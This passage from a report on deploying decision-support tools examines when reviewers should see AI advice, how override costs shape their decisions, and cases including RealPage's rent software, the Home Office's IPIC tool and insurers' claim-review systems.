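
Across all findings, the software was 94% accurate, the one-step group 91% and the two-step group 90%. But only 7% of the findings were present, so someone who answered "absent" every time would have been 93% accurate. Hospitals comparing workflows should therefore count missed findings and false alarms separately.

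The two-step group hardly used the advice, making 70 revisions in 10,560 judgments. Fogliato and colleagues put this at 5% of the findings on which the group had initially disagreed with the software. The group called the advice useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the one-step group. Both groups averaged just over three minutes an image.

The form's default also makes the first judgments harder to interpret. Every finding started at "no", so a radiologist who overlooked one still recorded it as absent. A hospital that wants a real first judgment should leave the fields blank. Filling in all 33 would be tedious, so the hospital might ask only about the few findings that matter most.

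### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing designs push people to think about a case before they rely on the AI. In the best-known experiment on AI advice, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs: delaying the advice, showing it on request, and requiring people to give their own answer first. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, report that requiring a first answer reduced overreliance more than explanations did in that experiment, but people trusted the system less. According to Fogliato and colleagues, cognitive forcing also took more time and made people less willing to work with the AI.

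These ratings matter because staff who dislike a workflow may find ways around it, such as typing anything into the first box. But lower trust may be desirable if the AI is often wrong.

Other early experiments with lay participants found smaller effects. Fogliato and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which requiring participants to make their own prediction first improved accuracy only marginally, and a 2021 experiment that detected no anchoring and no difference in performance.

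Spillner and colleagues then found the opposite of Buçinca's result. They recruited 300 people online and analysed the responses of the 298 who finished. Participants imagined working in a university's student support office and used grades and background data to judge whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI gave correct advice on 11 of the 15 students. About half the participants had to answer before they saw the advice.

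The odds of accepting wrong advice were about 1.6 times as high with two steps as with one. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, participants in the two-step group switched 35% of the time, far more often than the veterinary radiologists did. Spillner and colleagues suggest that the effort of making a first choice left people more open to the advice. Making that choice may also have made them aware of how unsure they were.

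This experiment gives good reason not to assume that answering before seeing the AI's advice protects against overreliance, but it is weaker evidence that doing so generally makes overreliance worse. Every participant saw the same four wrong recommendations, so the result depends heavily on the four students involved, and participants' mistakes had no consequences for anyone.

The study also gives deployers a reason to be careful about using staff surveys to judge reliance on the AI. Participants' stated trust was only weakly correlated with how often they agreed with the AI (r = 0.25). Stated trust was higher with explanations in the two-step workflow and slightly lower with them in the one-step workflow, but explanations had no significant effect on overreliance in either.

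### Doctors who see a language model's diagnosis first or second

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that gave 70 US doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model, with custom instructions. The trial assigned 27 doctors to see the AI's diagnoses and proposed next steps before giving their own. The other 43 worked through each case with conventional resources and recorded their answers before consulting the AI. In both groups, the AI then set out where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed and commented on each diagnosis, and the doctor could question it.

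Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the AI's advice came second and 85% when it came first. The AI alone averaged 87% in the trial's results, though the abstract gives 90%. The 3-point gap between the two orders had a 95% confidence interval of −1.7 to 7.6. The researchers planned the trial to detect a 10-point gap, so the result can't establish that the order makes no difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the test that would most affect a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

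Doctors in the AI-second group answered before seeing the AI's advice and again afterward, so comparing their answers shows what the advice changed. Scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. A hospital that compared only average scores would miss the 12 cases in which a doctor did worse after consulting the AI.

The trial also found that the doctor's answers could anchor the AI's. Doctors in the AI-second group pasted their own answers into the system with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of AI-second cases, compared with 3% of AI-first cases. The doctor may then mistake the AI's agreement for independent confirmation when the AI is partly repeating the doctor's own answers. A deployer can prevent this by having the model produce and save its answer before it receives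 the doctor's, and can still hide the model's answer until the doctor has finished.

An earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and others used the same cases with an ordinary chatbot and found no significant improvement in doctors' scores. Everett and colleagues attribute their better result to the structured comparison of the two opinions. If they are right, how the software brings the opinions together may matter more than which comes first. But the two trials involved different doctors, so the comparison between them isn't randomised. Written cases also leave out much of a consultation because no patient is present.

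### Four medical tasks and no single best order

*Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) compared several arrangements on four medical tasks. Two of the experiments compared showing the AI's advice immediately with showing it after a first judgment. For the last column of the table, the researchers simulated having a second doctor decide the case when the first doctor and the AI disagree, without seeing either answer.

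| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Advice at once | Advice after a first judgment | Second doctor on disagreement (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI, 14 radiologists | 76% | 80% | 84% | 77% | 87% |
| Electrocardiograms, 44 medical professionals | 54% | 70% | 82% | 66% | 63% |
| Spinal X-rays, 16 orthopaedists | 79% | 78% | not tested | 88% | 89% |
| Endoscopy videos, 256 specialists and trainees | 77% | 82% | not tested | 80% | 85% |

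In both direct comparisons, reviewers did better when they saw the AI's advice immediately rather than later, by 7 points for MRI and 16 for electrocardiograms. The MRI study tested the two workflows on different scans, so part of its gap could be because one set was easier.

The second doctor helped most on three tasks but was of little use for electrocardiograms. If h is the share of cases a doctor gets right, a is the share the AI gets right, and their mistakes are independent, the share of correct decisions is

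h × a + (1 − h) × a × h + h × (1 − a) × h.

The first term covers cases in which the first doctor and the AI are both right. The other terms cover cases in which only one of them is right and the second doctor sides with that one. The formula gives 87% for MRI and 64% for electrocardiograms, close to the simulated results. The doctors read electrocardiograms correctly only 54% of the time, so they can't settle many disagreements correctly.

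Calling in a second doctor only when the first disagrees with the AI takes fewer readings than having two doctors read every scan. The radiologists and the AI agreed on 68% of the MRI scans, so a hospital would need about 32 extra readings for every 100 scans. If the radiologists' and the AI's mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on about 5 of the 100, and no second doctor would look at those. The researchers only simulated this arrangement, by combining answers that doctors had already given, so the results leave out what might change once doctors know that a colleague will see their cases only if they disagree with the AI.

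In a two-step workflow, accuracy depends on how the reviewer handles disagreements with the AI. If she always keeps her first answer, she is as accurate as she would be alone, and if she always defers, she is as accurate as the AI. She can do better than both only if she can often tell which of them is right. Cabitza and colleagues measure this ability as "appropriate reliance" and offer formulas that use it to choose a workflow in advance. The formulas identified the most accurate arrangement in all four studies, but they don't reliably predict how accurate a two-step workflow will be. Applied to the study's own figures, the formula gives 78% for electrocardiograms and 77% for spinal X-rays, while the actual results were 66% and 88%.

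### How the screen changes the evidence a person demands

Advice can change what kind of mistakes people make without changing how many. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) distinguished between two tasks that a reviewer may confuse: testing her own hypothesis against the evidence and judging whether a recommendation looks sound. They worried that a reviewer who judges a recommendation will settle for less evidence.

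In one experiment, 290 people in the UK looked at word puzzles and judged whether a particular theme connected some of the 16 words in each. One group had no AI. Three groups saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. One of these saw only the recommendations, another also saw an explanation, and the third also had tools for exploring other interpretations. The last group had the tools but no recommendation.

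Benk and Miller used signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell a real theme from a false one (d′) from how much evidence they require before they say yes (c). If H is the share of real themes a person accepts and F is the share of false ones,

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F) and c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)],

where Z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve. A lower c means that the person says yes on weaker evidence.

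Compared with the group without AI, c was 0.19 lower with a plain recommendation, 0.34 lower with an explanation and 0.21 lower with the exploration tools. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly. c can fall with little change in accuracy. For example, investigators checking 1,000 files, half of which belong to a suspect, might accept 80% of the suspect's files and 12% of the others. If c falls by 0.34 and d′ stays at 2, they accept 88% and 20%. They are right about 84% of the time in either case, but the number of files they wrongly attribute to the suspect rises from about 60 to about 100.

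The participants without AI were already cautious, and a hospital worried about missed sepsis might welcome a lower threshold. But it should choose that threshold deliberately rather than get it as a side effect of the screen.

The evidence for leaving out the recommendation is less convincing. With tools alone, c was 0.09 lower than without AI, not a significant difference. But this result differs from that for a plain recommendation by only 0.10, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.06. Participants with tools alone also took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation. Knowing more about the puzzles did not protect people from the shift, but none of the participants was a professional reviewing real cases.

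A recommendation can also make people less willing to leave a question open. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people suspended judgment at a rate of 0.35 without AI advice and 0.01 with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the rate with advice only to 0.07. If "not sure" is a useful answer because it leads to another test or a colleague's opinion, a deployer has reason to collect the reviewer's answer before showing the advice.

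### A finished analysis or one built on request

Much professional work produces a plan rather than a yes-or-no decision. In that work, the choice is often between showing a finished analysis and letting the person ask for it piece by piece. Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026) compared these two approaches in *"ChatGPT, what am I missing?"*, using a humanitarian negotiation task. Participants had 15 minutes to read 15 documents about a refugee camp and prepare to negotiate food deliveries with the commander who controlled access.

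Some participants had only the documents and a notepad, and others also had a chatbot. Two other groups had a chatbot and a worksheet based on a professional manual, with sections for each side's interests, their common ground and a possible agreement. One of these groups received a worksheet that the AI had already completed. The other started with an empty worksheet, which the AI filled in from each participant's questions.

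The researchers scored participants' written answers on how many of the points identified by experienced negotiators they covered. AI support raised coverage by 3.65 percentage points, and the worksheets added 2.36 over the chatbot alone. Coverage was 3.19 points higher with the worksheet that started empty than with the completed one, but the interval ran from −0.14 to 6.52. The difference was clearer in how people worked. Those who started with the empty worksheet asked for more kinds of analysis and reported slightly less effort (6.17 against 6.55 on a seven-point scale), perhaps because they didn't have to digest a long document at the start.

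Neither worksheet made people much better at spotting what could go wrong with their own proposals. Only 52 of the 481 people who used the chatbot asked it to check or defend a claim. The chatbot gave advice only on request, and 18% of the participants who had it without a worksheet never used it.

The 800 participants were online volunteers, not recruited negotiators, and more than half of the 1,712 people who entered the study are missing from the results. Completion rates ranged from 45% to 55% across groups, so the people who finished may differ between groups. Ma and colleagues' study is therefore better evidence of how a workflow changes what people ask for than of how much it improves their preparation.

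### What a deployer can infer before testing

Separating accuracy from overreliance resolves some of the conflict between these experiments. In all four comparisons among professionals, the average score was higher when people saw the advice at once than when they saw it after making a first judgment, though only Cabitza and colleagues found a statistically clear difference. Higher scores would be expected if the AI is at least as accurate as the person and people follow it more closely when they see its advice at once. They don't mean that people who see advice at once are better at catching the AI's mistakes, and the veterinary radiologists seem to have been slightly worse at it.

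Confidence may explain why people ignored the AI's advice in some two-step workflows and gave in to it in others. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyzed 206 answers to reasoning puzzles where participants had initially disagreed with the AI. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer. The analysis was exploratory and included 27 people, but the result fits the contrast between radiologists doing familiar work, who rarely switched, and online participants predicting outcomes for unfamiliar students, who often did.

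Whether the advice comes before or after the other material on the screen probably matters too. *First Impressions* (2026) found that an AI summary of customer reviews influenced people more when they saw it before the reviews. When they saw it afterwards, they often didn't revise their opinion. A physician who has already examined the patient may likewise discount a late alert, even a correct one.

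If a model is clearly more accurate than the staff and mistakes are easy to reverse, showing the advice at once is a reasonable starting point. If the reviewer is there mainly to catch the model's errors, there is more reason to have her make her own judgment before she sees the advice. But seeing both answers doesn't ensure that she will resolve disagreements well. The deployer may do better to send important disagreements to a colleague who has seen neither answer, provided that the colleague is good at the task.

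Spillner and colleagues suggest a compromise: using two steps while evaluating a system and one step in daily work. The two-step evaluation would show how often advice changes a decision for better or worse, but not how staff behave when the advice appears immediately, so a local test has to include the workflow the deployer plans to use.

None of these experiments compared the two orders under different amounts of time pressure, so deployers should be especially careful when applying the results to a busy ward or court. The doctors in Everett's trial took about a minute longer per case when they answered first, a difference that was not statistically significant, and Spillner's two-step participants took 16.4 minutes to finish the study instead of 13.8. Staff may have an extra minute for a difficult diagnosis but not for each of several hundred alerts. If managers require a first judgment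 without allowing time for it, staff can enter whatever gets them to the advice fastest, and the hospital will record these entries as independent judgments.

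## Setting the cost of disagreement: reasons, time, targets and permission

After a reviewer has seen the advice and formed a view, she still has to enter a decision. In many systems, agreeing takes one click, while disagreeing takes a written reason, a phone call or a supervisor's approval. A simple model shows how much this difference can matter.

Let q be the chance, in the reviewer's judgment, that the advice is wrong. Following wrong advice does harm L, and so does rejecting right advice. Rejecting also costs her c more than accepting, in time, paperwork or trouble with her manager. Accepting has an expected cost of q × L, and rejecting has an expected cost of (1 − q) × L + c. She therefore overrides only when

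q × L > (1 − q) × L + c, or equivalently q > 1/2 + c/(2L).

With L = 100, the reviewer overrides the advice only if she thinks it is more than 50% likely to be wrong when c is 0, 60% when c is 20, and 80% when c is 60. At c = 100 she never overrides, however sure she is that the advice is wrong. A reviewer with c = 60 who thinks the advice is 70% likely to be wrong will accept it, although the expected harm is 70 if she accepts and 30 if she overrides. She bears c even when she is right to override, unlike the reviewer in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, who suffers only if her override turns out badly.

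The model assumes only two options and equal harm from both errors. If following wrong advice does harm A and rejecting right advice does harm R, the cut-off becomes (R + c)/(A + R), and the extra cost of disagreeing, c, still raises it.

It also assumes that the reviewer gives the harm as much weight as the organisation should, but the harm usually falls on someone else. If she treats a loss of 100 as a loss of 30, an extra cost of only 20 raises her cut-off to 83%.

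Finally, the model assumes that the reviewer already knows q, but in practice she has to look into the case first. Suppose 10% of the advice is wrong, and checking a case, at a cost of k, reveals whether it is. Checking is worthwhile only if k is less than 0.1 × (L − c). With L = 100, she will accept a checking cost of up to 10 if disagreement has no cost, but only up to 4 if disagreement has a cost of 60. Making overrides more costly therefore discourages people from looking for mistakes as well as from acting on them. The first effect is harder to notice, because a reviewer who never checked may have no doubts about the advice.

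### The Home Office's immigration tool

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, or IPIC, in immigration enforcement. The tool applies rules to case records, produces a prioritised list of people and recommends the next action to consider for each. A member of staff then accepts or rejects the recommendation.

Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained some of the training materials after a year of freedom-of-information requests. The group's *Automating the hostile environment* describes two differences between accepting and rejecting a recommendation. Officials have to explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and they have longer to change a rejection. The second difference is stranger, because a hasty acceptance is the mistake that could lead to enforcement against the wrong person.

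The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the UK's data protection and freedom-of-information regulator on one of these requests, gives the Home Office's account. The Home Office said that staff make every decision, that it encourages them to reject unsuitable recommendations, and that it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. Accepting a recommendation does not carry out the action, because an official still has to enter it in the main casework system.

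These replies deal with only part of the problem. Privacy International is worried about casework backlogs and "punishing targets", and an official with a target to meet saves time by accepting recommendations even if nobody counts how often she does. The second entry in the casework system helps her notice a mistake only if she reconsiders the case instead of copying the recommendation across.

The two sides also disagree about what IPIC recommends. The Home Office says IPIC only suggests which case an official should take forward, and plays no part in deciding applications, bail or removal directions. Privacy International points to training materials that mention bail conditions, returns and the EU Settlement Scheme, under which EU citizens apply to stay in the UK. The ICO considered the same materials and did not agree that they showed a broader use.

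It is reasonable to ask staff to explain rejections, because their explanations help the people who write the rules see where the rules go wrong. But if the Home Office collects explanations only for rejections, it learns only about the errors its staff caught. It told the regulator that it also checks a random sample of data from each rule every year. That may uncover faulty records, but it is not the same as rechecking cases in which an official accepted the recommendation.

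In August 2025 Privacy International asked the regulator to intervene. Its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* argues that "design nudges" and inconsistent guidance encourage staff to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. The complaint covers IPIC and a second tool, which recommends whether a person on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reports that officials used the second tool for more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023, and that Privacy International wants an order stopping the Home Office from processing personal data with either tool.

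Computer Weekly reported that the regulator was investigating the complaint, so the regulator had not yet reached a finding. In its 2024 notice, the regulator accepted that IPIC "is not an automated decision-making tool", but it was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold parts of some documents. It did not observe how officials use the tool, and whether their review is real enough to satisfy data protection law is a separate question.

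Nobody outside the Home Office can tell from the design alone how far the asymmetry changes decisions. The Home Office could measure the effect with a fairly inexpensive trial in which, for a few months, it asks a randomly chosen half of its officials to explain both acceptances and rejections. It could then compare the two groups' rejection rates and have experienced caseworkers recheck a sample of cases from each.

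### RealPage and the price of keeping yesterday's rent

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords every day. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and several states sued it under antitrust law, alleging that competing landlords were sharing private data through the software and using it to align their rents.

The amended complaint in the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025) has a section on how RealPage got landlords to follow its recommendations. The details below are allegations that were never tested at trial, because the case against RealPage ended in a settlement.

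Each morning, a property manager received a recommended price for each floor plan, a group of similar apartments. She could accept it, keep the previous day's rent or enter a different price. She could accept all the recommendations at once but had to reject them one by one, with "specific business commentary" for each. RealPage instructed managers that preferring another price was not a good enough reason. They had to name something the model could not account for, such as local construction. Keeping the previous day's rent counted as a rejection, so it took more work than accepting a recommended change.

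A property manager's rejections and reasons went to a pricing advisor, usually a RealPage employee. Managers were supposed to finish their review by 9:30 a.m. The advisor accepted the agreed prices within an hour and took any dispute to the regional manager, who was typically the property manager's boss. A manager who wanted to cut a rent that the model recommended raising could expect her boss to hear about it. One client complained that RealPage had "made it hard to do anything but" accept the recommendations.

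RealPage's auto-accept applied any recommendation within preset limits, which defaulted to a change of 3% a day and 8% a week. A partial version applied larger recommendations up to the limit, so if the daily limit was 4% and the software recommended a 5% increase, the rent went up by 4%. These limits did not cap the total change over longer periods. If the software recommended the default maximum of 8% every week, a rent could rise by 36% in four weeks without anyone approving it. That is an extreme case, but it shows why a landlord using auto-accept also needs a limit on the total change.

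In internal guidance, RealPage told staff to confirm that auto-accept was on when they set up a new client. If a landlord did not want it, advisors learned to suggest turning it on with limits of 0%, so that it would never accept a change. The landlord lost nothing by agreeing, but from then on the advisor only had to argue for wider limits. In internal training, RealPage described the goal as clients who would let the feature run with limits so wide that it accepted every recommendation.

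Landlords who used the advisory service also agreed to align their leasing agents' commissions with the goal of revenue growth, and to judge the software by that growth instead of occupancy. A manager who lowered a rent to fill an empty apartment might then look worse on that measure even if her decision was sensible.

The landlords' settings were sensitive information that competitors wanted. According to the Department of Justice, in 2018 a director at Willow Bridge asked her counterpart at Greystar, a competing landlord, about its use of auto-accept, and the Greystar director told her the company's standard limits and which days of the week it used the feature.

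Landlords accepted an average of 40–50% of RealPage's price recommendations for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023. RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted if the final price was within 1% of it. Nearly 60% of final prices were within 2.5% of the recommendation, and more than 85% were within 5%.

The Justice Department argues that the acceptance rate understates RealPage's influence, because it leaves out managers who moved part of the way towards a recommendation. It also leaves out the software's later adjustments to individual apartments. But the rate can overstate influence too. If a manager rejects a recommended increase from $2,000 to $2,015 and keeps the old rent, RealPage would count that as an acceptance, because $2,000 is within 1% of the recommendation. The 85% figure has the same weakness to a greater degree, because many prices would have been within 5% of the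 recommendation even if the manager had never seen it. To measure the software's influence, someone would have to compare these prices with those managers choose without a recommendation.

At least half of the final prices differed from the recommendation by more than 1%, despite the comments and the advisors. Even with these problems, then, the figures don't suggest that managers accepted every recommendation. The allegations are better evidence of what RealPage was trying to achieve than of how far it succeeded.

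RealPage denies wrongdoing. Its lawyer Stephen Weissman said there had been "a great deal of misinformation" about how the software works, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* (2025). He argued that RealPage's past use of pooled private data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies, because rents in signed leases are typically lower than advertised rents. Fortune (2025) notes that landlords do not have to follow the software's suggestions. The Justice Department acknowledges in its complaint that managers could override them, but the dispute is partly about the burden that overriding placed on managers.

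### What the RealPage settlement changes

The Department of Justice and RealPage announced a settlement in November 2025. Most of it limits how RealPage may use landlords' private data, but the Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) also covers the software's settings.

| | As alleged | Under the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a recommendation | Each rejection needs a reason, which a pricing advisor reviews | RealPage may not prohibit, discourage or impede rejections |
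| Auto-accept | RealPage presets the limits at 3% a day and 8% a week | Each user has to set the limits |
| Range of recommended prices | Prices can go above the top of the market range but not below the bottom | Users must be able to let prices go as far below the range as above it |
| Incentives | RealPage trains advisors to widen clients' auto-accept limits | RealPage may not reward clients for accepting prices, or its own staff for getting them to accept |

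A separate limit on daily changes to a recommendation must also be the same for increases and decreases, at a percentage the user chooses. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains that the old arrangement favoured price increases and that renters should benefit when the market falls. A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the department can extend by up to 18 months. The judgment lasts seven years unless the department ends it after four.

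The Department of Justice received eight public comments on its settlement with RealPage and still supported the terms (Department of Justice, 2026, *United States et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al*). A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage admitted nothing, and North Carolina's own case was still active after the approval (WSOC-TV, *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*). Renters had also brought class actions accusing dozens of corporate landlords of fixing rents through the software. In October 2026 another federal judge gave final approval to about $360 million in settlements of those cases (Monterose, 2026, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*).

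The ban on impeding overrides is unusually strong for a rule about software design, but it binds the vendor and leaves landlords much freedom. The Department of Justice expressly allowed property owners and managers to record in the software why they rejected a price. A landlord that wants its staff to follow the recommendations could presumably still require a reason for every rejection and none for an acceptance. Rejecting a price would then take a property manager much the same extra work as before, now required by her employer.

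Bulk acceptance is another grey area because the terms don't mention it. A monitor would have to decide whether letting users accept 20 prices at once but reject them only one at a time "impedes" rejection. The auto-accept term makes users set their own limits, so RealPage can no longer rely on a default that most clients leave alone. But a landlord might still enter 3% and 8%, especially if its staff are used to those numbers.

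### Time and targets in US health insurance

A health insurer can make it hard for staff to disagree with a prediction by measuring them against it or giving them too little time to examine a case, even if it never asks for written reasons for disagreeing.

naviHealth, a company owned by UnitedHealth Group, managed care for older people who had left hospital and needed rehabilitation, often in a nursing home. Its software, nH Predict, estimated how many days of care each patient would need. In 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported in the health news outlet STAT that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Even as an average over many patients, such a target leaves little room for those who recover slowly unless others go home early.

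A target of this kind changes c without changing the software's screen. A case manager who thinks a patient needs another week can say so, but the extra days count against her. UnitedHealth has replied that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. It describes the tool as a guide to the care a patient may need, and says that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. That may accurately describe who signs the decision, but it doesn't explain why anyone would need a target for staying close to a guide.

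Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that very few patients appealed denials, and that those who did won about nine times in ten. This doesn't mean that 90% of all denials were wrong, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

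ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that doctors at Cigna, another large insurer, had used a system called PxDx to deny more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The system compared the procedure on each claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay and grouped the mismatches, and doctors could sign off the denials in batches. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. Even a two-minute look at each file would have taken 10,000 hours, so Cigna would have needed many more doctors.

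Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple sorting tool and not AI, that it speeds up payment of routine claims, and that it does not stop anyone getting care because it operates after treatment. Patients may still have to pay the bill if a claim is denied. The doctor faces a prepared denial, a button for signing denials in batches and no time to open the file, whether or not the tool counts as AI. In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed part of a class action over PxDx and allowed the rest to proceed.

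Both cases rest mainly on reporting, internal documents and unproven claims, and neither shows what the same staff would have decided without the target or with more time. They do show that an insurer gives up almost nothing by granting staff a right to override if targets or lack of time keep them from using it.

### When overrides make decisions worse

If most overrides are mistakes, making them harder will improve decisions. The difficulty of disagreeing is therefore not always a fault to remove, even though it has looked like one so far.

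The strongest evidence for this comes from bail decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city, where an algorithm recommends whether to release or detain each defendant. It compares the pretrial misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) that resulted from the judges' overrides with what following the algorithm would have led to.

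Judges differ in how many people they release, and a lenient judge will see more misconduct because more of her defendants are free. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 70% of defendants, they compared that group with the 70% whom the algorithm scored as least risky.

Some of those people had stayed in jail because the judge overrode the algorithm, so nobody could observe what they would have done if released. The researchers estimated these missing outcomes by extrapolating from judges with different release rates. The city assigned cases to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants, and the people a lenient judge released provided evidence about those a strict judge detained.

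On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% beat it. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The results held up under several definitions of misconduct and several ways of estimating the missing outcomes. This version of the study was a working paper that had not been peer-reviewed.

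The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants, so a court could not have identified the better ones by their override rates. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. They then detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

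In a court like this one, placing a burden on every override would probably help on average, because it would stop many more bad overrides than good ones. But whether a judge still overrode the advice would depend on her confidence, not her skill, because q in the formula is her own estimate of the chance that the advice is wrong. A judge who is badly shaken by a violent crime may be very sure of herself and override despite the burden, while a more careful judge with a good but uncertain reason follows the advice.

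Angelova and colleagues also describe research from other fields. Hiring managers who often overrode test-based recommendations made worse hires, and most departures from a guideline on treating an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. However, doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they knew more.

### When staff catch the tool's mistakes

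Research on child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, suggests the opposite. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect to the county's hotline, a call worker decides whether to open an investigation. Since 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has used county records to score the risk that the child will later be removed from home, on a scale from 1 to 20. For the highest-risk families, the default is to investigate, and a worker who disagrees needs a supervisor's approval to override it.

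For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores, without the workers knowing. For *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores the tool should have shown. They found that workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. Other information, including what the caller had told them and the family's records, seems to have helped the workers notice that some scores made no sense.

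Cheng, Stapleton and others (2022) later studied racial disparities in decisions made with the same tool. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, it would have investigated reports about Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than reports about white children. With the workers' decisions, the gap was 9 points. This doesn't prove that the individual decisions were better, because some of the reports that workers set aside may have concerned children in danger. But if the county had made overrides much harder, the gap would have widened, probably without anyone intending it.

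These results fit with the bail study better than they first appear to, because people who can spot an absurd score may still be bad at improving on a reasonable one. The Allegheny workers were catching faults in the tool's inputs, and they could compare the score with the caller's account. The judges were mostly disagreeing with a working algorithm about which defendants posed a higher risk, and most people are poor at that kind of prediction.

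A deployer therefore has a better case for making overrides harder if it has recently validated the tool on its own cases, checks the input data separately, and has measured outcomes showing that its staff's overrides do more harm than good. The case is weak if the tool is new or relies on patchy records, or if staff routinely have information that the tool lacks. It is also weak if the affected person has little chance to appeal, since the reviewer may be the last person able to catch a mistake. IPIC seems closer to Allegheny than to the bail court in this respect. Privacy International cites thousands of cases in which immigration records carried the wrong name, photograph or status, and a caseworker who knows the file is well placed to spot such errors.

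### Checking acceptances as well as rejections

To discourage careless overrides without rewarding careless agreement, a deployer can ask for reasons whether users agree or override, review a sample of decisions, or send some cases for a second opinion.

If reviewers have to give a reason whichever way they decide, c falls to roughly zero, but reviews take longer. Suppose an office handles 1,000 recommendations a day, staff accept 900 and reject 100, and each reason takes a minute to write. Writing reasons only for rejections takes less than two hours of staff time a day, while writing them for every decision takes nearly 17. Staff would soon paste in a stock phrase for acceptances, or copy whatever explanation the tool displays. The office would do better to require reasons for both acceptances and rejections only where the stakes are high, and to ask which fact in the file the reviewer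 relied on.

RealPage's rule for comments had some merit. A manager had to name something the model could not account for, the kind of information that the best bail judges used well. But the rule pressured managers to accept the model's recommendations, because it applied only to rejections and the comments went to a company that wanted acceptances. It was also too narrow, because a model can include a fact and still give it the wrong weight.

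Sampled review is usually less burdensome than requiring a supervisor to approve every override. Suppose an office's reviewers accept 900 of the system's recommendations a day and override 100. A supervisor who approves every override does 100 checks a day and reviews none of the acceptances. If she instead rechecked a random tenth of all decisions, she would also do 100 checks, covering 90 acceptances and 10 overrides. Reviewers would then face the same chance of scrutiny whatever they decided, so scrutiny would no longer give them a reason to agree with the system. After 20 working days, the office would have rechecked 1,800 acceptances. If about 6% were wrong, it could estimate that rate to within roughly one percentage point, which it couldn't do by checking only overrides. However, nine in ten bad overrides would take effect unchecked, so sampling suits decisions that the office can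 still reverse.

A second opinion before a decision is worth more when the decision is hard to reverse. The colleague who gives it should have no stake in the result and should not have seen either answer. Allegheny's supervisors and RealPage's pricing advisors both reviewed overrides, but the pricing advisors worked for the company whose recommendation was in question. The colleague's skill also matters. In the bail study, a colleague chosen at random would most likely have been another judge who did worse than the algorithm.

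Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy on overrides suits everyone, and that courts might learn from their most skilled judges and constrain the least skilled. An organisation could similarly give more freedom to staff with a good record, but it would need reliable outcomes for each person. A caseworker who makes 50 overrides a year, each with a 50% chance of being right, has a one-in-ten chance of getting at least 30 right by luck. Until an organisation has years of data, it can more safely vary the rules by type of case, making overrides easy where the tool has known weaknesses and requiring a second opinion where staff have tended to do worse than the tool.

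## Testing the decision environment, not only the model

Override rules, like the other settings a deployer controls, can change decisions while the model stays the same. The deployer therefore cannot judge from the model's accuracy how good the decisions will be.

Suppose two offices use a model that is right in 90 of 100 cases. In environment A, accepting an output takes one click and overriding it takes a written explanation. Reviewers there keep 99% of the right outputs and correct 10% of the wrong ones. In environment B, reviewers have more time and don't have to explain an override. They keep 90% of the right outputs and correct 60% of the wrong ones.

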